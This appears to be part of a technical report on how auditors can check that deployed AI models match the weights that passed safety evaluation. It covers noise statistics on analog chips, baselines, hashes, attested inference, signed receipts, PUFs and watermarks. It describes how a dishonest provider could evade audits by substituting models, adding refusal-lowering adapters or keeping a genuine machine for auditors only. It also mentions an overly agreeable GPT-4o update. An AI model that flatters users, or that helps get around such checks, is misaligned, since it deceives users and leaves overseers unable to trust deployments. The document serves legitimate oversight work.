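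Most verifiers can't read individual weights, only outputs that each depend on many weights. Programming errors in the weights already make an honest chip's outputs differ from the digital reference, and a change one-tenth as large in each weight shifts the outputs by roughly one-tenth as much. If the errors in an image classifier's 1,000 outputs were independent, a change the verifier knew to look for would stand out by about 3 standard deviations on a single image, and an unknown change by 0.2. Testing different images would add information, but a verifier that sees only the chosen label or token loses most of the detail in the outputs.

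### What repeated queries can average out

Averaging the results of a repeated query removes only some of the noise. Suppose one output has a persistent error with a standard deviation of 1.0, caused by programming errors and stuck cells, and fast read noise with a standard deviation of 0.5. The total error of a single reading has a standard deviation of √(1.0² + 0.5²), or about 1.12. Averaging 100 readings lowers this only to slightly above 1.0, because the persistent error is the same every time.

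Spreading the readings over a longer period would also average out some of the slow read noise, but it would give the chip more time to drift or change temperature. Repeated readings can change the weights. Diware, Yaldagard and colleagues describe read-disturb, in which many reads change the resistance of memory cells and reduce the network's accuracy.

Different prompts are more useful than repeated ones because they draw on the weights in different combinations. Testing several chips also helps, because each one has its own programming errors. If 25 equally noisy chips hold the same file, averaging their outputs reduces the persistent error from 1.0 to 0.2. A provider that substitutes a model on all its chips may therefore be easier to catch than one that alters a single chip.

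A simple average works well only if the chips are of similar quality. *RACE-AIMC* (Yousuf and Lueker-Boden, 2026) simulated six chips with very different noise levels, all running the same small image classifier. Averaging the six outputs gave 75.3% accuracy, compared with 81.0% for the best chip alone.

### A baseline for each chip

A verifier can cancel the persistent error by measuring it when the provider installs the chip. In the example above, the average of 100 readings has a random error of 0.05, so the difference between an old average and a new one has a standard deviation of about 0.07. A change that shifts the output by 0.1 is then a shift of 1.4 standard deviations, up from 0.1 standard deviations without the earlier measurement. For a known change, combining 20 outputs with independent noise would raise this to about 6 standard deviations. These figures assume that the verifier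 has corrected for drift and temperature.

Yousuf and Lueker-Boden run 3,000 images through each simulated chip and a digital reference, and calculate the average difference for each output. They subtract this difference to make the chip more accurate, but a verifier could save it as a baseline to compare with later measurements.

They then choose a chip and a confidence threshold using 2,000 other images, and measure the error rate on 5,000 new ones. The chip answers only when its confidence meets the threshold, which happened for about 71% of the images. In five runs, the 95% upper limit on the error rate among these answers never exceeded 8.9%. A different model with equally few errors would get the same certificate, so the certificate doesn't identify the model. Still, a verifier should also keep its test inputs separate from those used for calibration, since calibration may make a chip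 look better on the inputs it used.

If the provider had already loaded a substitute model at installation, later tests against the baseline would only confirm that the substitute was still there. The verifier therefore has to compare the chip with the evaluated model before recording the baseline. That comparison can't cancel out the programming errors, so it is less sensitive than later comparisons with the baseline.

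### Reading back the cells

Reading back the weights stored in the cells would be the most direct check at installation. But different methods of measuring the same cell can give different values because of leakage, interference and mismatched circuits. *Hardware-Aware Model Design and Training of Silicon-based Analog Neural Networks* (2026) compares four sets of inputs for measuring the weights on an analog chip. The verifier would have to use the same method each time, preferably the one the provider used when programming the chip. Otherwise, a difference between methods could be mistaken for a change to the model.

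The chip also needs circuits that can read the cells precisely enough. *Online Fault Detection and Diagnosis in RRAM* proposes a circuit that compares a cell with several reference levels in a single read. Three levels, for example, could place the cell in one of four ranges. This may be enough to find a faulty cell, but not to detect a shift of one-tenth of the programming error. More reference levels would give a finer reading.

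The verifier also has to allow for any transformation of the weights, such as Karfakis and Gupta's rotations, and make sure that the readings come from the cells. A dishonest provider that controls the readout software could return numbers from a digital copy of the evaluated weights, with realistic noise added.

### Secret inputs and repeated safety evaluations

Testing with secret inputs requires less access to the hardware. The verifier sends each input only once or twice and compares the outputs with those of the evaluated model or with the chip's baseline. For an image classifier, the verifier can make as many inputs as it needs by running the one-shot optimisation from different starting images. This requires a copy of the evaluated weights, or help from someone who has one.

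For language models, this kind of optimisation has the same problem as Zhang and colleagues' search for border inputs. A verifier could instead choose ordinary prompts on which the evaluated model and likely substitutes give different logits. This would work best if the verifier could read the logits, since sampled text would add more noise. A baseline requires running the same input at least twice. As with replies saved at evaluation time, the verifier should therefore record baselines for many inputs at installation and use only a few in each audit.

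The verifier can repeat the safety evaluations on randomly chosen chips, without access to the cells or a copy of the weights. This tests the behaviour that matters, including any changes that drift has caused. If a tenth of the chips carry an altered model, a random sample of 29 has about a 95% chance of including at least one. But an altered model can pass if it still behaves well on the test prompts, and a large evaluation takes time on every sampled chip.

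A two-stage test could reduce testing time. The abstract of a related study on image-generating networks describes giving every simulated chip a short test, then fully testing only those with unclear results. Fewer than 1% of bad chips passed, and the process was up to 7.26 times as fast as fully testing every chip. In a safety audit, the short test could check whether a chip's refusal rate is within an agreed margin of the evaluated model's.

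These methods work best together. At installation, the verifier could check the chip by read-back or a full evaluation, then record a baseline of its responses to secret inputs. The verifier could use the same inputs for frequent checks afterwards. Occasional safety evaluations on randomly chosen chips would test whether small, hard-to-avoid changes, such as drift, have added up to a difference in behaviour.

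### What happens to the baseline after recalibration

A verifier can allow for some forms of recalibration. If the provider reports the number it uses for the global drift correction, the verifier can undo the correction before comparing. The provider can also record any digital settings it recalculates and the data it used to recalculate them.

Rewriting the weights is different because it gives every cell a new programming error. In the earlier example, two measurements of the same output usually differed by about 0.07. If one was taken before a rewrite and the other after, they would usually differ by about 1.4, because the old and new persistent errors are independent. This would happen even if the provider wrote exactly the same file, so comparing outputs with the old baseline could no longer reveal a small change.

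Normal maintenance could hide a substitution. Ahmed and Tahoori suggest recalibrating or retraining a chip that fails the test, testing it again, and returning it to service if its score is low enough. This makes sense for finding faults, but retraining replaces the evaluated weights, and a dishonest provider could also load a different model at this point.

The verifier should test the chip against the old baseline just before a rewrite, and against the evaluated model afterwards, before recording a new baseline. Programming errors again limit the check after the rewrite, so each rewrite gives the provider another chance to make a change too small to notice. The provider could declare a maintenance schedule in advance, and the verifier could investigate any unscheduled rewrites.

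The verifier should keep the original reference from the evaluation and compare the chip with it after every rewrite. Comparing each new baseline only with the previous one would let small changes accumulate. If a provider shifted each weight by 0.1s in the same direction at every rewrite, the total change after ten rewrites would be as large as a typical programming error.

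## Tying the weights to the machine

On a digital chip, a verifier can avoid numerical comparisons by checking the weight file. The file's cryptographic hash is a short code that changes if even one bit of the file changes. If the evaluators record the hash of the weights they tested, anyone who has the deployed file can check whether it is the same file.

Model names are much less reliable. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o overly agreeable, then reversed it within four days, without changing the model's name. Ristea and Mavroudis (2026) point out in *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* that researchers who had tested the model days earlier could not know whether their findings still applied. OpenAI also returns a code called system_fingerprint, which is supposed to change with the configuration. Ristea and Mavroudis collected 69,600 of these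 codes for six model names over two months. None of the names, including the dated versions that customers choose to get a fixed model, stayed stable enough to identify one system.

A hash identifies a file exactly, but it doesn't show that the provider uses that file to answer customers.

### From start-up to a signed report

The purpose of attestation is to close this gap. A chip signs a statement about the software it has loaded, using a secret key that outsiders can't extract. The software runs in a trusted execution environment, a protected part of the machine whose memory the operator can't read or change. NVIDIA's Hopper and Blackwell GPUs can be part of such an environment if the server also has a suitable Intel or AMD processor. Nertney and Mandakolathur (2025) describe the GPU's part in *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs*, the company's own white paper. The whole procedure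 works roughly like this:

1. The GPU starts up and runs only firmware that NVIDIA has signed. A key fused into the chip proves the GPU's identity.
2. The processor starts a virtual machine and measures it, which means hashing the firmware, the operating system's kernel and the configuration.
3. The virtual machine and the GPU agree on an encryption key, and the virtual machine checks a signed report from the GPU. Programs can use the GPU only if this check succeeds.
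4. The verifier sends a nonce, a random number that it has never used before.
5. The processor signs the measurement together with the nonce.
6. The verifier checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificates, checks the nonce, and compares the measurement with the one it expects.

Duddu and He (2026), in *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations*, write the signed report as

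σ = Sign(Hash(code), nonce).

Without the nonce, a provider could start the right software once, save the report, and send it again after loading something else.

The GPU's report doesn't cover the model. NVIDIA's *GPU Claims* lists what the report can establish, including the driver and firmware versions, whether debugging is off and whether the nonce matches. None of the items concerns weights, so a genuine H100 would pass the same checks whatever model it was running. Evidence about the model has to come from the software on the processor.

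### Weights that load later

The processor measures the virtual machine at start-up, but serving software usually loads the weights from disk afterwards, so this measurement does not cover them. Tinfoil (2026), a company that sells access to models in trusted execution environments, explains its solution in *How Tinfoil Proves Exactly What Model Is Running*. Tinfoil splits the weight files into 4-kilobyte blocks and combines the blocks' hashes in a Merkle tree, the structure that TAO also uses. The root hash goes into a configuration file, whose hash the processor measures at start-up. The attestation report therefore covers the weights before the machine has read any of them.

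The operating system then checks every block against the root hash as the serving program reads it. If a single bit is wrong, the read fails. Each block needs a 32-byte hash, so the tree adds about 0.8% to the size of the files. By Tinfoil's own measurements, loading a model from a fast disk takes about 80% longer with these checks, but the model then runs at full speed.

Inference runs at full speed because the checks stop once the weights are in GPU memory. From then on, the verifier relies on the measured software to use the weights unchanged. Serving software can quantise weights while loading them, or combine them with an adapter, even when every block passes the check, so the verifier also needs to know how the provider started the program. *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI* (2026) describes a system in which attestation covers the start-up commands as well as the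 software and the expected hashes of the model files.

The verifier also needs to know which measurement to expect. Tinfoil's *Attestation Architecture* describes a public log of expected measurements that the company can add to but can't delete from. For a public model, anyone can download the same version, package it by the same fixed rules and check that the root hash matches.

A software update changes the measurement, even if the weights stay the same. Keeping a separate hash for the weights lets the verifier see that only the software has changed. The verifier could then run a short behavioural test instead of repeating the whole evaluation. Some test is still necessary because an update can make the answers worse even when the weights are right, as the faults at Anthropic in 2025 showed.

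### Linking the report to a reply

A valid report is of little use to a customer whose requests go to another machine. Tinfoil prevents this by tying the report to the connection's encryption key. The protected virtual machine creates the key pair itself, includes the public key in its signed report and never releases the private key. Before sending a prompt, the customer's software checks that the connection uses the key in the report. Only the attested machine can then read the prompt, so nobody outside it can answer with another model or insert a hidden instruction.

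Tinfoil's customers connect to a router, which runs in its own protected environment and checks the machines that run the models. The router accepts the latest release from the public repository assigned to each model, so it would also accept a release with new weights if Tinfoil published one. A customer who wants the evaluated model therefore has to compare the root hash in the current release with the one recorded at the evaluation.

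An encrypted connection gives evidence only to the customer, and only at the time. Duddu and He propose a signed receipt for each reply, which the customer could show to a regulator later. Their software hashes the system prompt, the input, the model's measurement and the output together, then signs the result. Using the hardware to sign every receipt would be slow, so the environment creates its own signing key and has the hardware certify that key once. The environment also hashes the weights only once, at start-up, so a receipt can't reveal later changes the software made to them. *KNOX* (2026) uses similar receipts so that nobody can silently replace one of several models working together.

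Attestation also makes it harder for a provider to treat audits differently from ordinary requests, as long as every customer's software checks the report automatically. If only the auditor checks, the provider can keep one genuine machine for audits and serve everyone else from cheaper ones.

### Recording the hash at evaluation

If evaluators test a closed model through an ordinary interface and the developer sends them a hash, they can't tell whether the hash belongs to the model they tested.

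In *Attestable Audits*, Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025) run the evaluation inside a trusted execution environment. The developer loads the encrypted weights and the auditor loads the encrypted test. The environment hashes both, runs the test, and signs a statement that links the score to the two hashes. When customers use the model later, another environment checks that the model's weights have the same hash before answering, and signs a statement linking the reply to the model and its score.

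The prototype ran Llama 3.1 8B on ordinary processors in Amazon's cloud. It produced 1.84 tokens per second, compared with 202 on a GPU without protection. In the paper's table, the protected version cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens, about 48 times the GPU's $0.12. The paper's introduction gives the cost as 21.7 times that of a GPU, but this figure appears to be for processors without the protected environment.

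GPUs that support confidential computing do this with much less overhead. *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights* (McCann-Sayles and Verma, 2026) reports on tests by the Brussels think tank Pour Demain with GLM-5.1, a model with about 744 billion parameters, on eight H200s. The protection made ordinary inference 6.7% slower. With tools that let auditors record activations, the slowdown was 33.4%. The GPU itself runs at nearly full speed, but all its traffic with the processor has to be encrypted, and the tools made the processor send many more separate instructions. The post comes from Tinfoil, whose product the think tank used. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) reports similar slowdowns for ordinary inference, less than 7% for a Llama model with 8 billion parameters and almost none for one with 70 billion.

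### What the verifier has to trust

Attestation requires trusting the hardware manufacturer, unlike cryptographic proofs of inference, such as those of Anchuri and colleagues, which rely on mathematics. Anyone who obtained the manufacturer's signing keys could forge reports, and faulty firmware could sign a false one. Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the same audit on hardware from several manufacturers so that each party can choose which one to trust, but a flaw in any one manufacturer's hardware could then leak the weights.

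The verifier also has to trust the measured software. A measurement shows which program is running, but somebody has to read the code and confirm that it does what the provider claims. This check only works if others can build the program from the published code and get the same hash, as Tinfoil says they can with its virtual machine.

Physical security may be the biggest problem for safety audits. Confidential computing mainly protects customers from a cloud company's software and staff, and NVIDIA's white paper puts sophisticated physical attacks out of scope. A provider that rents its servers would need the cloud company's help to tamper with them, but the provider being audited may own the data centre and need no help. For a provider that owns its data centre, attestation should probably be combined with inspections or tamper-evident seals. Schnabl and colleagues note that researchers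 have also published attacks on several trusted execution environments. The verifier should therefore reject attestation reports from machines without the latest security fixes.

Few customers can use attested inference with the best-known models. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), Google and Amazon rent out protected machines but don't offer attested inference through their main model services, and Anthropic and OpenAI don't document it. Anthropic has published a paper on designing such a system, mainly to keep weights and prompts secret. *Beyond Training* estimates that providers could comply within two to three years if a regulator required attested inference, because the hardware is already in use.

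### When the deployed file has another format

If a provider quantises the model or compiles it for another chip, the file's hash changes. The new hash does not show how much the file has changed.

One solution is for the provider to make the conversion reproducible by publishing the conversion program, its version and settings, and any data it uses. The verifier then converts the evaluated file in the same way and compares hashes. This works only if the program produces the same bits every time, and the rounding differences that affect inference can also affect conversion. Suppose a program stores weights in steps of about 0.1, so that a weight of 0.25 lies about halfway between two steps. If one chip calculates the step size as 0.0999999, the weight is 2.5000025 steps and rounds up to 3, but if another calculates 0.1000001, the weight is 2.4999975 steps and rounds down to 2. The two files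 would behave almost identically but have unrelated hashes.

Schnabl and colleagues avoid this problem by converting the model inside a trusted execution environment. The environment hashes the original file, quantises it, hashes the result and signs a statement that the quantised file came from the original. Nobody has to repeat the conversion, but the verifier has to trust the hardware.

Neither method shows that the converted model behaves like the original. Schnabl and colleagues suggest that a provider could audit the quantised model and deploy the full one, treating the audit as a valid approximation. Their results support this only weakly. The 4-bit model answered 51.4% of MMLU questions correctly, and the paper gives both 54.6% and 58.9% for the 16-bit version. On a test of toxic answers, the rates were 2.4% and 2.6%, or about 12 and 13 of 500 prompts. The earlier example of an equivalence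 test with a 2-point margin had more prompts, about 860. Evaluating the converted file directly and recording its hash is safer, and it removes the need to reproduce the conversion.

### Weights built into the chip

Taalas, a company in Toronto, removes the loading step by building the weights into the chip. Its first product, the HC1, contains Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. *Hardwired*, an article about the company, explains that the weights are in mask ROM, memory whose contents the factory fixes permanently. To make a chip for another model, the factory changes two of about 100 metal layers, which Taalas says takes about two months. The company also claims 17,000 tokens per second for each user, 74 times the speed of an NVIDIA H200, but nobody had published an independent test when the article appeared.

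No software update can replace these weights, so a verifier that knows which version of the chip is answering also knows the base model. But the HC1 also has rewritable memory, which holds the context and can hold adapters. An adapter could make the model less likely to refuse dangerous requests without changing the built-in weights. So the provider would have to disclose the adapter's hash and prove which adapter the chip has loaded.

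The built-in model also differs from the one Meta published. Taalas stores most of the weights in its own 3-bit format and the rest in 6 bits, which lowers the quality of the answers. It plans to use standard 4-bit formats in the next version. A safety evaluation of Meta's 16-bit file doesn't directly apply to the HC1, so evaluators should test the chip itself. One evaluation could then cover every chip made with the same metal layers, as long as none is defective and the adapter and settings are the same.

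The verifier still has to confirm that the replies come from an HC1, because a provider could connect customers to an ordinary GPU instead. If the company's figures are right, an H200 would generate only about 230 tokens per second for each user, so a very fast reply would be some evidence that it came from an HC1, although a much smaller model running on a GPU could also be fast.

### Where the hash ends on an analog chip

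On an analog chip, a hash can verify the weight file only until the chip writes the weights to its memory cells. After that, read noise and drift would produce a different hash each time the cells were read, even if nobody had tampered with the chip.

Attestation could still make the statistical tests more trustworthy. If the digital processor that programs the cells could sign reports, it could record the hash of every file it writes, so a provider could not pass off a substitution as routine maintenance. The same processor could attest the software that reads back the cells, which would stop the provider from returning numbers from a digital copy instead. Neither step would show that the cells hold the right values, so the verifier would still need to compare the readings with the evaluated weights.

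### Physical unclonable functions

Analog hardware makes weights harder to identify, but its imperfections can help identify the device. A physical unclonable function (PUF) is a component whose output depends on tiny manufacturing differences that nobody can copy. The verifier sends an input, called a challenge, and checks whether the response matches the one expected from that device. A PUF identifies an individual chip, whereas a numerical hardware fingerprint usually identifies only the type of chip. Weak PUFs give few responses and are mainly used to create secret keys, while strong PUFs can respond to a huge number of challenges.

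Pavanello, Marchand and colleagues (2023) describe a photonic version in *Security layers and related services within the Horizon Europe NEUROPULS project*. The project aims to protect a photonic AI processor for small devices. Its PUF splits a laser beam into many paths on a chip and mixes the light again, so slight differences between the paths change the output. The planned attestation protocol uses the PUF to check the device's memory:

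1. The verifier sends a challenge c₁ and a timestamp t.
2. The PUF turns c₁ into a response r₁. The device uses r₁ and t to choose a random order for its blocks of memory, m₁ to mₙ.
3. The device calculates h₁ = Hash(m₁, r₁). It then feeds each response back into the PUF to get the next one, and continues with hᵢ₊₁ = Hash(mᵢ₊₁, rᵢ₊₁, hᵢ).
4. It returns the last hash, hₙ. The verifier has a copy of the correct memory and a model of the PUF, so it can calculate the same value. It accepts the device if the hashes match and the answer arrived in time.

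Without the time limit, a device with altered software could move the altered parts around while calculating the hash, so that they are never in the block it is reading. Reading the blocks in random order makes this harder, and the photonic PUF is fast enough to allow a tight limit.

The protocol assumes a perfectly reliable PUF, because one wrong bit changes every later hash. If a check used 1,000 responses of 256 bits each and one bit in 100,000 were wrong, an honest device would fail about 92% of the time. The verifier's model of the PUF is another weakness, since anyone who stole it could calculate the right responses without the device. Pavanello and colleagues describe these as plans for the project and discuss their resistance to attacks only in general terms.

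A successful check identifies the device and the contents of its digital memory, including any copy of the weights stored there. It doesn't cover the optical components that carry out the multiplication. Their settings may have drifted from the stored copy or never matched it.

### Watermark columns

*Integrated Security Mechanisms for Weight Protection in Memristive Crossbar Arrays* (Rahman and Burleson, 2025) proposes putting a mark inside the analog array. Memristors are memory cells that store a value as electrical resistance. The design adds two columns of memristors that hold a fixed pattern instead of weights. While the model runs, the owner measures the currents from these columns and checks that they match the pattern. The columns look like ordinary ones, so a thief who copies the array can't easily find and remove them.

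The design also includes a secret key that changes which input goes to which row. In simulations of an array with 256 rows and 128 columns, adding the security features increased power use by 9.8% and delay by 5.5%. The simulations used made-up weights and did not test how reliably the owner could recognise the mark on real, noisy cells.

The mark identifies the owner of the design. It depends only on the two extra columns, so a provider could replace the weights in every other column without changing the mark. The extra columns might still be useful in an audit, because the verifier knows what they should contain. If they use the same kind of cells as the rest of the array, their currents would show roughly how much the cells have drifted. That would help the verifier predict how far the weights should be from the evaluated ones if nobody has replaced them.
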